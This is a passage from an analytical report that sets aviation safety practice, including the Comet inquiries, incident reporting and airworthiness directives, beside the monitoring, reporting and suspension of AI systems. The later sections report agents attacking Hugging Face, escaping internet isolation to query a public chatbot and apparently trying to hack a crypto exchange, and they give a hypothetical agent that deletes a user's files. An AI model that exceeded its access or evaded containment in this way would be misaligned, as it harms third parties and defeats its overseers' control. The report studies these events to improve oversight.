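The customer needs to know how much the results vary without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different result in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases when asked again. A change of 3 per cent after an update could therefore be ordinary variation. The measure also misses changes in the content of an answer, as *RADE* acknowledges. It could easily have missed the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because it counts a flattering answer as an answer.

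An airline can look up which modifications each of its aircraft has had, but customers of an AI provider often cannot find out what changes have been made to the system they use. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the published test results may then describe a different system from theirs. These customers also cannot tell whether two failures a month apart came from the same version.

### Failures that monitoring misses

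The insurer in the earlier example checks 2,000 decisions a week, so a fault that affects one decision in a million would appear in those checks about once in ten years. A fault confined to a small group can also have little effect on the overall error rate. If the error rate rises from 4 to 24 per cent for one customer in a hundred, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the chart's allowance. The insurer would need to identify that group in advance and chart it separately.

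Some failures look like good work. A busy employee may accept an invented legal reference, and a second model may also fail to flag it, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Users may even prefer the faulty version.

Monitoring based on complaints misses whatever people do not report. Participants in NIST's workshops said that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned of the GPT-4o fault partly because so many people posted about it. The examples were funny or shocking and easy to reproduce. A company may never learn of a fault that affects only a few people and doesn't make an entertaining post.

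### What AI companies learn from usage

AI companies use classifiers, which are models that label each conversation for signs of prohibited use, and in some cases monitors that read activations. These tools can check far more conversations than people could, and staff can then review what the classifiers flag. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected and stopped a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to do much of the work. The attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Monitoring limited the damage, but Anthropic detected the misuse only after it had begun.

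A classifier, like a probe, tests only for what someone chose in advance, whereas Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns that no one has specified. Dai and colleagues explain that it groups similar conversations and then has Claude label each group, so staff can study general patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic said that Clio had helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation was enough to identify the network.

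Rao and colleagues report that Clio cannot establish what a user intended, and that more detailed results put privacy at greater risk. A rare but serious failure could also go unnoticed in a summary of a large group of mostly harmless conversations.

Usage data can reveal the scale of a problem that hardly appears in incident reports. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of that year, so this share would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. Only OpenAI had the data to make the estimate, and it could choose whether to publish it.

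Nobody can monitor models with public weights in a similar way, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the conversations or the failures.

### How aviation reports failures and near-failures

When engineers learned that exhaust was cracking the skin of some Comets, they inspected every Comet. Reporting rules are meant to ensure that a problem on one aircraft routinely leads to checks on others, including those of rival airlines.

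In the United States, an aircraft maker must tell the FAA about certain serious failures and defects within 24 hours of determining that one occurred. Airlines must report a list of faults within 96 hours. The list includes cracks larger than the maker or the FAA allows, so the reports cover some precursors to failure as well as failures. In the European Union, staff and organisations generally have 72 hours to report occurrences that could endanger an aircraft.

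Mandatory reporting works less well for mistakes that only the crew knows about. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of such near-failures since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA, which can, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

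A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975 and can criticise the FAA as well as airlines and aircraft makers. It recommends changes, but the FAA decides whether to order them.

### Reporting duties for AI

AI laws have adopted the idea of a reporting deadline, but cover far fewer events.

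| Rule | Who must report | Usual deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | August 2026 in the original Act |

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the two state laws as narrow. The laws apply to a handful of developers, cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require public disclosure. California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law seems to cover a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which affected very many people but caused no single catastrophe.

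The EU's law applies to more ordinary uses, such as hiring and credit. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetimes. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, within ten days if someone has died and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not say how providers should analyse their data, and that no one has to combine or publish the reports that authorities receive. They also consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow.

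Articles 72 and 73 of the Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Both articles depend on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so a delay would also postpone most of their practical effect.

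The state laws also leave a gap, because they require reports from a model's developer, while a hospital or bank that uses the model is more likely to see the harm first. Aviation closed this gap by placing duties on both aircraft makers and airlines.

### Incident databases

Volunteers and public bodies have tried to make up for the lack of official reports. The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation's databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed it when it held 962 incidents based on 4,743 reports, mostly from the news and trade press.

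News stories seldom explain why a system failed, and the database has no investigators to find out. Since its editors began looking for public responses from the companies involved, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had one. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database has fallen short of its original purpose, although it is useful for studying who takes responsibility after a failure.

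In one case they cite, official investigators published detailed reports after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. Another researcher used those reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

### The missing denominator

A count of incidents cannot show whether a system is becoming more dangerous. If reports about a chatbot double while its use triples, the risk per conversation has fallen by a third. More press attention can also raise the count when neither use nor risk has changed.

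Airlines record every flight, so safety analysts can calculate accidents per flight or per hour flown. Mengesha and colleagues tried to do something similar for chatbots by estimating how many conversations American users had with them about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
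| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

On these figures, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, but the uncertainty is large. Using rough margins of error, the researchers estimated a 59 per cent probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10 per cent probability that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

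The calculation also relies heavily on data from one company. OpenAI had published the share of its users who showed signs of suicidal intent and the quality of its models' responses in difficult test conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to all the main chatbots. The fall in the harmful share therefore essentially reflects OpenAI's own account of its improvement. The true figures could be quite different if other companies improved less or if the test conversations were harder than ordinary ones.

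News databases would have given a much poorer estimate. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers found one individual case in the OECD's incident monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of these cases involved physical harm, whereas the estimate counted bad responses, most of which journalists would never hear about.

AI companies already have the usage totals that outsiders need, but they would have to agree on a unit, since an agent that works for a day has many more chances to fail than a chatbot that answers one question. Separate totals for chats, agent tasks and hours of agent work would be more useful than a single number. Even good totals may not be enough to measure deliberate misuse, because attackers hide their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

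### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators are now deciding how to monitor learned systems on aircraft. In guidance published in 2024, the EU's regulator, EASA, asks makers to decide before approval what data the aircraft must record, and then to use that data to check that the learned component is as safe in service as they assumed. The component should also detect inputs outside the conditions it was designed for.

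The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes a "learned" system, which stays fixed in use, from a "learning" system, which continues to change. A maker can test a fixed version before release and treat each update as a design change. A system that changes during flight would need continuing checks as well. The FAA proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building experience from there.

A component that doesn't change still needs monitoring because its failure rate depends on where people use it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs that the component gets wrong. Suppose a camera system misses every runway sign in heavy rain and none otherwise. If it rains heavily during 2 per cent of its encounters with signs at one airport and 10 per cent at another, the system will miss 2 per cent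 of signs at the first and 10 per cent at the second.

Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The safety target allows about two missed signs in 10,000. By the rule of three, an airline would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the target. At the assumed two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights, which a busy fleet could complete fairly quickly.

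The airline would also have to find the signs that the system missed. The system gives no alert when it misses a sign, and a pilot who sees the sign and stops has nothing unusual to report. The aircraft would need to record its position and its detections so that analysts could compare them with a map of the airport's signs. The map gives analysts an independent source of correct answers, which they seldom have for a chatbot.

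### Whether AI should copy aviation

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a government system for reporting harm from AI. They argue that it could reveal dangers regulators had not anticipated, and could help companies prevent further failures by warning them of those at other companies. It might also cost less than other forms of regulation, because companies would have to report only when something went wrong.

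The most basic objection is that nobody has settled what counts as an AI incident. Rao and colleagues found that existing databases use different criteria. An engine fire is a failure on any aircraft, but a violent scene written by an AI system may be a good answer for a novelist and a harmful one for a child. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it as evidence comes in, because broad criteria can make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. A narrow list is sensible for mandatory reports but poor at finding new dangers, which was the main reason for having a reporting system. The system therefore also needs a voluntary channel with much looser criteria.

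Dai and colleagues propose a reporting channel for the people a system affects. They would describe their bad experiences, and an administrator would look for patterns across the reports. One complaint about a hospital's AI note-taker might prove little, but fifty complaints that it confuses the timing of medicines would give the hospital a specific fault to investigate.

Aviation's model of incident reporting is harder to apply to diffuse harm. An air accident has a time, a place and a list of victims, but a chatbot that makes millions of people slightly more confident in false beliefs may leave no individual with anything to report. For such harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies, much as health authorities track a common illness through population studies as well as individual cases. An incident system would not replace these, and a low number of reports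 would not show that diffuse harm was rare.

Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, since a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation's confidential reporting system addresses only part of this problem, because it protects individual pilots and controllers who admit mistakes but does not protect manufacturers from claims after an accident. A similar system for AI could let engineers and safety staff report near-failures in confidence to a body with no power to punish them. Giving companies the same protection after someone has been harmed would probably produce more reports, but it could deprive victims of evidence they need.

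Even a confidential reporting system needs money and staff. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting system may cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect its benefits to be greater. Someone has to read the reports, recognise which ones describe the same fault, and have enough access to the AI system to find the cause. Aviation pays for specialists to do this work. If a law set a deadline for AI reports without funding anyone to investigate them, the resulting database would have many of the weaknesses of the existing ones.

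## Suspending service, finding the cause and deciding when to resume

Monitoring can show that a system is dangerous long before anyone knows why. The operator then has to decide whether to stop using it and, later, what would justify starting again. BOAC stopped its Comet services as soon as it heard of the Elba accident. It resumed them ten weeks later without knowing the cause, and another Comet was lost sixteen days after that.

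### The ten weeks after Elba

The first suspension was BOAC's own decision. The minister did not withdraw the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, so the aircraft could still legally carry passengers. On 11 January 1954 BOAC's chairman met the Ministry's accident investigators, the Air Registration Board, de Havilland and its engine company at London Airport. They set up a committee under C. Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering, with members from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board.

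According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, the committee had to decide which modifications BOAC needed to make before it could properly ask the minister to let services resume. A committee can agree on what to modify without knowing what broke, so this task differed somewhat from finding the cause. The committee drew up six groups of possible causes.

| Possible cause | What the committee examined |
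|---|---|
| Flutter, a dangerous vibration of the control surfaces | Wear or breakage in the mechanism that moves the surfaces |
| Failure of the main structure | Very high loads from gusts, and any part that past experience made suspect |
| Flying controls | Faults in the hydraulic power units and their linkages |
| Fatigue | Mainly the wing |
| Explosive decompression of the cabin | Damage from loading steps, repairs to it, and hidden defects in window panels |
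| Engine installation | Every source of fire the members could imagine |

The committee had a specific reason to suspect the wing. At about the time of the accident, cracks had appeared near the wheel wells of the first prototype, which was under test at Farnborough, after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. There was no similar evidence of fatigue in the cabin, and de Havilland's designers still trusted their 1953 life test. The committee's only measures against fatigue were one modification and two special inspections, all on the wing.

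When the committee finished, it still considered fire the most likely cause. BOAC modified many parts of the engine installation and other systems. It also had steel plate fitted around the engines to contain a broken turbine blade, although no blade in that type of engine was known to have failed.

Abell sent in his report on 17 February. Two days later BOAC's chairman told the minister that, if no new sign of the cause emerged before the work was complete, the airline would have taken every possible step. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Once the modified aircraft had passed flight tests, his Board saw no reason to keep them out of service. (The inquiry's report dates this letter 4 April, which must be a slip, because the Comets were flying again by then.)

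The minister also consulted the Air Safety Board. Its chairman, Sir Frederick Bowhill, replied on 5 March. He acknowledged that "no cause has yet been found" that would satisfactorily explain the Elba disaster. But the Board believed that "everything humanly possible" had been done, saw no justification for special restrictions, and recommended a return to normal use after the modifications and flight tests. The minister agreed, and Comet passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

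These opinions were not fully independent. The Air Registration Board had representatives on Abell's committee, and its chairman, Brabazon, was also a member of the Air Safety Board. So was Sir Arnold Hall, who would soon direct the Farnborough investigation. Several bodies endorsed the resumption, but all relied on much the same list of causes.

### The argument for resuming

The case for flying again can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

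1. The modifications deal with every cause that the committee could imagine.
2. The true cause is one that the committee could imagine.
3. So the modifications have removed the danger.

The first premise failed, although the second looks weaker. Fatigue in the cabin was not hard to imagine, since the committee had listed both fatigue and explosive decompression. The Elba aircraft was destroyed by fatigue that led to explosive decompression. But the committee had looked for fatigue in the wing, and for decompression in the window panels and repaired damage. Neither search covered the skin around the cut-outs, and no modification dealt with the actual fault.

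The committee had ruled out the cabin skin as a cause because of the 1953 test, and nobody on it seems to have asked again whether the test specimen was representative. The committee needed to check its reasons for excluding a cause as carefully as its reasons for suspecting one.

Even if both premises had been reasonable, neither would have been certain. Suppose the members were 80 per cent sure that the true cause was on their list, and each modification had a 90 per cent chance of curing the fault it targeted. The chance that the danger had gone would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Flight tests could not have raised this figure much, because a few successful flights are almost no evidence against a fault that took 1,290 flights to destroy an aircraft.

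The decision had serious arguments in its favor at the time. In March nobody expected the navy to recover nearly as much wreckage as it eventually did, so waiting seemed unlikely to reveal much. An Indian court had already explained the Calcutta accident, which left one unexplained loss. If airlines had to explain every accident before flying a type again, they might have to scrap sound aircraft because the evidence lay at the bottom of the sea. The cabin also appeared to be among the most thoroughly tested parts of the Comet.

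The timing is harder to defend. If fire was the most likely cause, the engines were the obvious place to look for evidence. Salvage crews raised them on 15 March, still attached to the centre of the wing, and they reached the engine company on 21 March, two days before passenger flights resumed. The engineers had designed and fitted the protective plate without examining the engines from the crash. A few more weeks would have allowed them to test the committee's leading theory. If the theory had failed, that would have been a good reason to go back over the list.

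The authorities could also have allowed limited service. Carrying only freight for some months would have put crews at risk but not passengers, whatever the cause turned out to be. It would have been expensive, and the authorities had little reason to consider it after the Air Safety Board advised against special restrictions.

### What the engines showed

After the Naples accident, which killed 21 people, the Minister of Supply, who controlled the Royal Aircraft Establishment, told Hall to investigate the whole problem with all the resources at Farnborough. Hall's team began by reviewing the Abell Committee's conclusions. Both aircraft had broken up in similar conditions near the top of the climb, which suggested a single cause. The second had broken up despite the modifications, which narrowed the search by seeming to rule out many of the causes they were meant to fix.

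The team investigated several explanations at once. While they put the cabin of one Comet through pressure cycles in a water tank, pilots flew another, G-ANAV, unpressurised to look for flutter and other faults that only flight could reveal. After the cabin in the tank failed from fatigue, the team concentrated on fatigue but kept checking other explanations all summer.

Meanwhile, the engine company had found what looked like the failure the Abell Committee had feared. One of the Elba aircraft's four engines had lost its turbine disc, which had torn out through the exhaust cone. But in the other three engines, the hubs that held the discs had cracked in the same places and were about to break. Four engines were unlikely to develop the same fault at the same moment, so the engineers looked for a cause outside the engines.

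The engineers suspected that the whole wing had suddenly pitched nose-down while the turbines were spinning. A spinning disc resists being tilted, and the resulting force would bend its shaft sideways. To test this, they hung a running engine in a frame, pulled it up to one side like a pendulum and let it swing. When the engine was swinging at nearly 180 degrees a second, its hub broke in the same way as those from the wreck. The engine damage was therefore a result of the break-up.

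The fire, which the committee had thought the most likely cause, also turned out to be a result of the breakup. It had burned the centre of the wing but not the outer wings or the front and rear of the cabin, so these must have separated before it took hold. Italian pathologists had found that the victims were burned after death and had injuries from explosive decompression.

### The redirected search

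For the navy's search, dockyard workers at Malta had fitted out two salvage vessels and a third ship with underwater television in under a fortnight. Nobody had used underwater television for such a search before. The ships reached Elba on 25 January and worked in water about 130 to 180 metres deep. The camera located the first wreckage on 12 February.

The Farnborough team could tell from the damage how the main pieces had struck the water. To check its account, the team built wooden models of the Comet that broke up near the wing, where it suspected the cabin had failed. It released the models from a balloon at the appropriate speed and a height reduced to the same scale, and photographed their fall. The pieces came down as the team had expected from the damage.

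Most of the wreckage lay in a small area, but the engineers reasoned that if the cabin had burst, some large pieces should have blown clear and landed elsewhere. They asked for a new search beneath several miles of the aircraft's path, back towards Rome. The sea deepened quickly in that direction, so the searchers had to use trawl nets. An Italian fishing boat trawling there recovered the panel with the aerial windows, where the first fracture had occurred. The engineers had predicted that pieces of the cabin would be there, which makes the panel stronger evidence than if it had turned up by chance.

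Two parts of the left wing reached Farnborough at the same time. One was a piece of aileron, the hinged surface that rolls the aircraft, with paint from the cabin on it. The other was part of a small upright plate called a fence. Its inner face was scored and had scraps of fibreglass and wood jammed into it, probably from the cabin floor, while its outer face had no comparable damage. Debris had evidently flown outwards from the cabin across the wing while it was still in place.

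### Eliminating the other causes

Lord Cohen also had to consider explanations other than fatigue. B. Jablonsky, an expert witness who worked mainly on wooden propellers, blamed the adhesive that held the cabin skin to its lengthwise stiffeners. He argued that the skin cooled much faster than the stiffeners in a climb, and that the temperature difference, as much as 60 or 70 °C, pulled the glued joints apart.

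Measurements on G-ANAV showed a temperature difference of only about 10 °C in steady flight. Jablonsky objected that this revealed little about a climb. Cohen thought the objection had some force but rejected the theory on other evidence. The adhesive had worked well in other aircraft, and the joints of the Comet in the water tank were sound after 3,521 hours of airline flying. Many glued joints in the wreck had failed, but so had every other kind of joint nearby, because the rear of the cabin had hit the sea open end first.

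Some suspicious facts proved irrelevant. Fuel had overflowed from the Elba aircraft's left wing at Karachi and Beirut on the way to Rome, and engineers knew that a particular sequence of refuelling errors could damage the outer tanks. The wreckage showed that any such damage had not caused the accident. Cohen also asked for more evidence about the valves that limited cabin pressure, and concluded that dangerously high pressure was too unlikely to be a probable cause. The only remaining doubt was Walter Tye's statistical one about fatigue.

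The Abell Committee had also worked through a list of causes, but it had no positive evidence for any of them and tried to remove them all by modifying the aircraft. The Farnborough team eliminated causes by examining the wreckage, and it had direct evidence for the one that remained. A similar cabin had failed from fatigue, and the recovered panel showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole. The team's conclusion would therefore have depended much less on having a complete list of causes.

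### Replaying an AI failure

The Elba aircraft had broken up, so Hall's team had to test a different Comet, whose cabin lasted more than twice as long. An AI developer can often test the same system that failed by running the same weights again on the input that led to the failure.

Suppose an agent that manages documents has deleted a customer's files. The developer loads the same version of the model, restores the conversation and memory as they were just before the deletion, and runs the next step 200 times. The agent deletes the files in 60 runs. The developer then removes one old note from the agent's memory and runs the step another 200 times. This time the agent deletes the files in four runs, so the note clearly contributed to the failure.

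This experiment shows when the agent fails but not why. The model may have treated the note as permission to delete files, or the note may have made the files look like temporary copies. Other notes could have the same effect, so deleting this one might not prevent the next failure. Similarly, the water-tank test showed that a Comet cabin could fail after about 3,000 flights, but the engineers needed strain gauges and calculations to explain why its life was so short. A comparable explanation of the agent's failure would require a reliable account of what happens inside the model, which the available tools seldom provide.

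Replay also has practical limits. If a failure has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring at a given step, the developer would need to replay that step about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again, by the rule of three. The developer also needs to have kept the weights, the system prompt, the settings and the responses of any tools. If an agent attacked a website, the developer has to use an imitation of the site to prevent another real attack, and the imitation may lack whatever triggered the first one. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators could not run the main model at all.

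### Three faults in Claude

Sometimes the fault lies outside the model's weights. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults in the computer systems that ran its models, which had made Claude's replies worse during August and early September.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until a routine change on 29 August made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. A wrong setting on some servers caused the second fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

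The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the server chooses from the most probable ones. The compiler fault sometimes made the server leave out the most probable fragment. In December 2024, engineers had installed a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the compiler fault.

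Users complained, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults affected different models and kinds of hardware at different times, so no single explanation fit the complaints. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine, and therefore which failures they could replay.

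Even an exact replay might have misled them, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the compiler fault appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. If a logged failure disappears when engineers run the same weights on a different server, they have some reason to suspect the server, but they need many runs on both to be sure.

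Anthropic did not suspend Claude while it investigated. It corrected the routing, reversed the wrong setting, and replaced the operation that triggered the compiler fault with a more exact but slightly less efficient one. Its engineers understood each fault well enough to choose a specific remedy, but by then about a month had passed since the first fault appeared.

### Going back to the previous version

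OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update much faster. It restored the previous version in about a day, roughly four days after the release was complete.

OpenAI did not yet have a firm explanation. In the account it published that May, it wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the flattery. They included new uses of memory, more recent data and a signal from users' ratings, which OpenAI particularly suspected. The diagnosis was plausible, but the company did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

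The developer did not need a diagnosis to restore service safely, because it could return to the previous version, which had already been in wide use without showing the fault to the same degree. The Comet had no safer version to return to, and the modified aircraft of March 1954 had the same cabin as before. The diagnosis still mattered for the next update, because a developer that does not know which change caused a fault may introduce it again.

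Returning to an older version has risks, because that version may lack a security fix or may not work with tools that have changed since. The developer can also do this only while it controls the copies, since nobody can withdraw a model from people who have downloaded its weights.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

The closest parallel to the Comet's return to service involves models that OpenAI had not yet released. On 20 July 2026 the company discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended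 for release.

OpenAI resumed work in stages, an intermediate course that the British authorities did not take in 1954. It first restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. By 18 August some work had resumed, but a significant amount had yet to move to more secure systems. The largest planned training run remained on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the models' behaviour.

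OpenAI also changed its rule for responding to alarms. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The Air Safety Board had taken the opposite approach when it asked for a justification for restricting the Comet. OpenAI's rule will interrupt some harmless work, and the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

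These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 33 days after the announcement, an agent being tested on searching for information found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the earlier measures had been insufficient. He also reported that an outside research firm, Transluce, had found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this, so the extent of the problem was unclear when the company set its conditions for restarting.

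OpenAI would resume when it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The validation dealt with the known route, and the red-teaming was meant to find unknown ones. Red-teaming improves on listing causes in a meeting because an attack can succeed in a way its planners did not expect, though it still covers only what the testers try.

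OpenAI described its conditions for resuming more loosely to the press. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It gave no measurable level of confidence and judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. BOAC, by contrast, had to satisfy a minister and two advisory boards, though their agreement did not prevent the second accident.

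OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had identified the gap the agent had used. But closing the gap did not explain why the agent went beyond its instructions, and other agents might still try a different route. OpenAI therefore relied largely on containment, which should limit harm whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour.

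OpenAI has since described stricter controls. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported on 23 October that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. The November document adds that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a central order can halt research models' output within 35 seconds.

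Separating an agent completely from the internet is safer than blocking routes one at a time, because it does not require a full list of routes. However, the agent in September was already supposed to be separated from the internet. The new policy still depends on the barrier holding, and if the barrier fails, rapid shutdown helps only if a monitor notices.

### Writing down the case for restarting

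During the second pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide whether training should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. OpenAI acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is difficult to foresee.

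A safety case for the Comet in March 1954 would have had to explain why the cabin was not a likely cause. The obvious evidence was a test specimen that had withstood 18,000 pressure cycles. An independent reviewer could have asked what had happened to that specimen before the test. It had been overloaded, and de Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that this might have lengthened its life. A reviewer of a training run could similarly ask which escape routes the developer has ruled out, on what evidence, and whether anyone outside the team has tried to prove that evidence wrong.

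## Requiring changes to a design already in service

A grounded fleet can return to service only if someone changes the aircraft or shows that they were already safe. After the water-tank test, nobody could argue that the Comet's cabin was safe, so it could return only if it was changed. In November 1954, de Havilland and the government each told Lord Cohen what they would do next, and he endorsed both statements in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report.

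### The redesigned Comet

De Havilland undertook to use thicker metal in the pressure cabin and to strengthen and redesign the windows and other cut-outs. It aimed to lower the general stress enough that a stress concentration at a rivet hole, or even an accidental crack, would not be dangerous. The metallurgist A. J. Murphy had also recommended lowering the general stress as the answer to scatter.

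A modest reduction in stress can make a large difference. In the equation that Withey fitted to the Comet's cracks, the rate of growth depends on the fifth power of the stress. If the skin were 25 per cent thicker, the same pressure would produce 80 per cent of the stress, and a crack of a given length would grow at 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its former speed. (The 25 per cent is only an example. De Havilland's statement gave no thickness.)

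The company also set a stricter standard for repairing cracks. A repaired part had to be as strong, and last as long, as if it had never cracked. De Havilland's staff had drilled holes at the ends of cracks in the Elba aircraft without having to show that this restored the parts' original strength and life.

Other changes dealt with faults that had not caused the Elba accident, including weak areas of the wing, vents that could spill fuel near the hot jet pipes, and exhaust that buffeted the cabin skin. Cohen welcomed these changes because he could not rule out such defects as a cause of the Naples accident. When investigators cannot prove what caused an accident, it makes sense to fix other possible causes as well as the most likely one.

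The Air Registration Board also changed its demands on manufacturers, who would have to test complete pressurised cabins in tanks, at least until engineers understood fatigue much better. For certain new types, they would have to provide at least two airframes, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The 1956 rule against using a strength-tested cabin for the life test made the separation explicit.

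Cohen rejected proposals to make factory inspectors answer to the Board instead of the manufacturer, or to have the Board run a second set of inspections. He thought the manufacturer had to remain responsible for quality, and that the existing system, in which the Board supervised the manufacturer's own inspectors, was essentially sound. Regulators still delegate a great deal of work to manufacturers.

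The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as the Comet 4. The FAA could not establish how de Havilland's changes reached older Comets already in service, and found no binding order requiring them. The minister had little need for such an order, because he had withdrawn the certificate of airworthiness and de Havilland had to satisfy the Board to get a new one. But most defects do not justify grounding a whole fleet, so a regulator also needs a way to order a particular change by a particular date.

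### From defect report to binding order

In the United States, a change to an aircraft type in service usually goes through four stages.

1. **Report.** The maker reports certain defects to the FAA. Since 2005 Boeing has had a formal agreement under which its own review board considers problems found in service and decides whether they threaten safety.
2. **Advice.** The maker tells airlines what it recommends. A service bulletin signals a notable problem and an alert service bulletin a potentially critical one, while a service letter usually just passes on information. An airline can generally decide for itself whether to follow the advice.
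3. **Order.** If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or stop flying them. It normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but can skip this step in an emergency.
4. **Compliance.** The directive sets a deadline, often in flights, flying hours or calendar time. The airline records what it did, and when any repeat inspection is due. It may use a different method if the FAA accepts that the result is safe enough.

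An FAA manager quoted in Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) said Boeing makes about 4,000 reports a year under the agreement. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to directives. Since roughly one or two in every hundred reports lead to a directive, much depends on how the maker and the regulator sort them.

The FAA ordered inspections of the engine mountings on every DC-10 and MD-10, two related Boeing types, after a single operator reported a crack in a bracket. On the MD-11, a later aircraft with a similar mounting, operators found at least ten failures of another part, but these did not prompt such an order.

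### The warnings before Louisville

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft barely cleared the end of the runway and crashed into an industrial area. All three pilots and twelve people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

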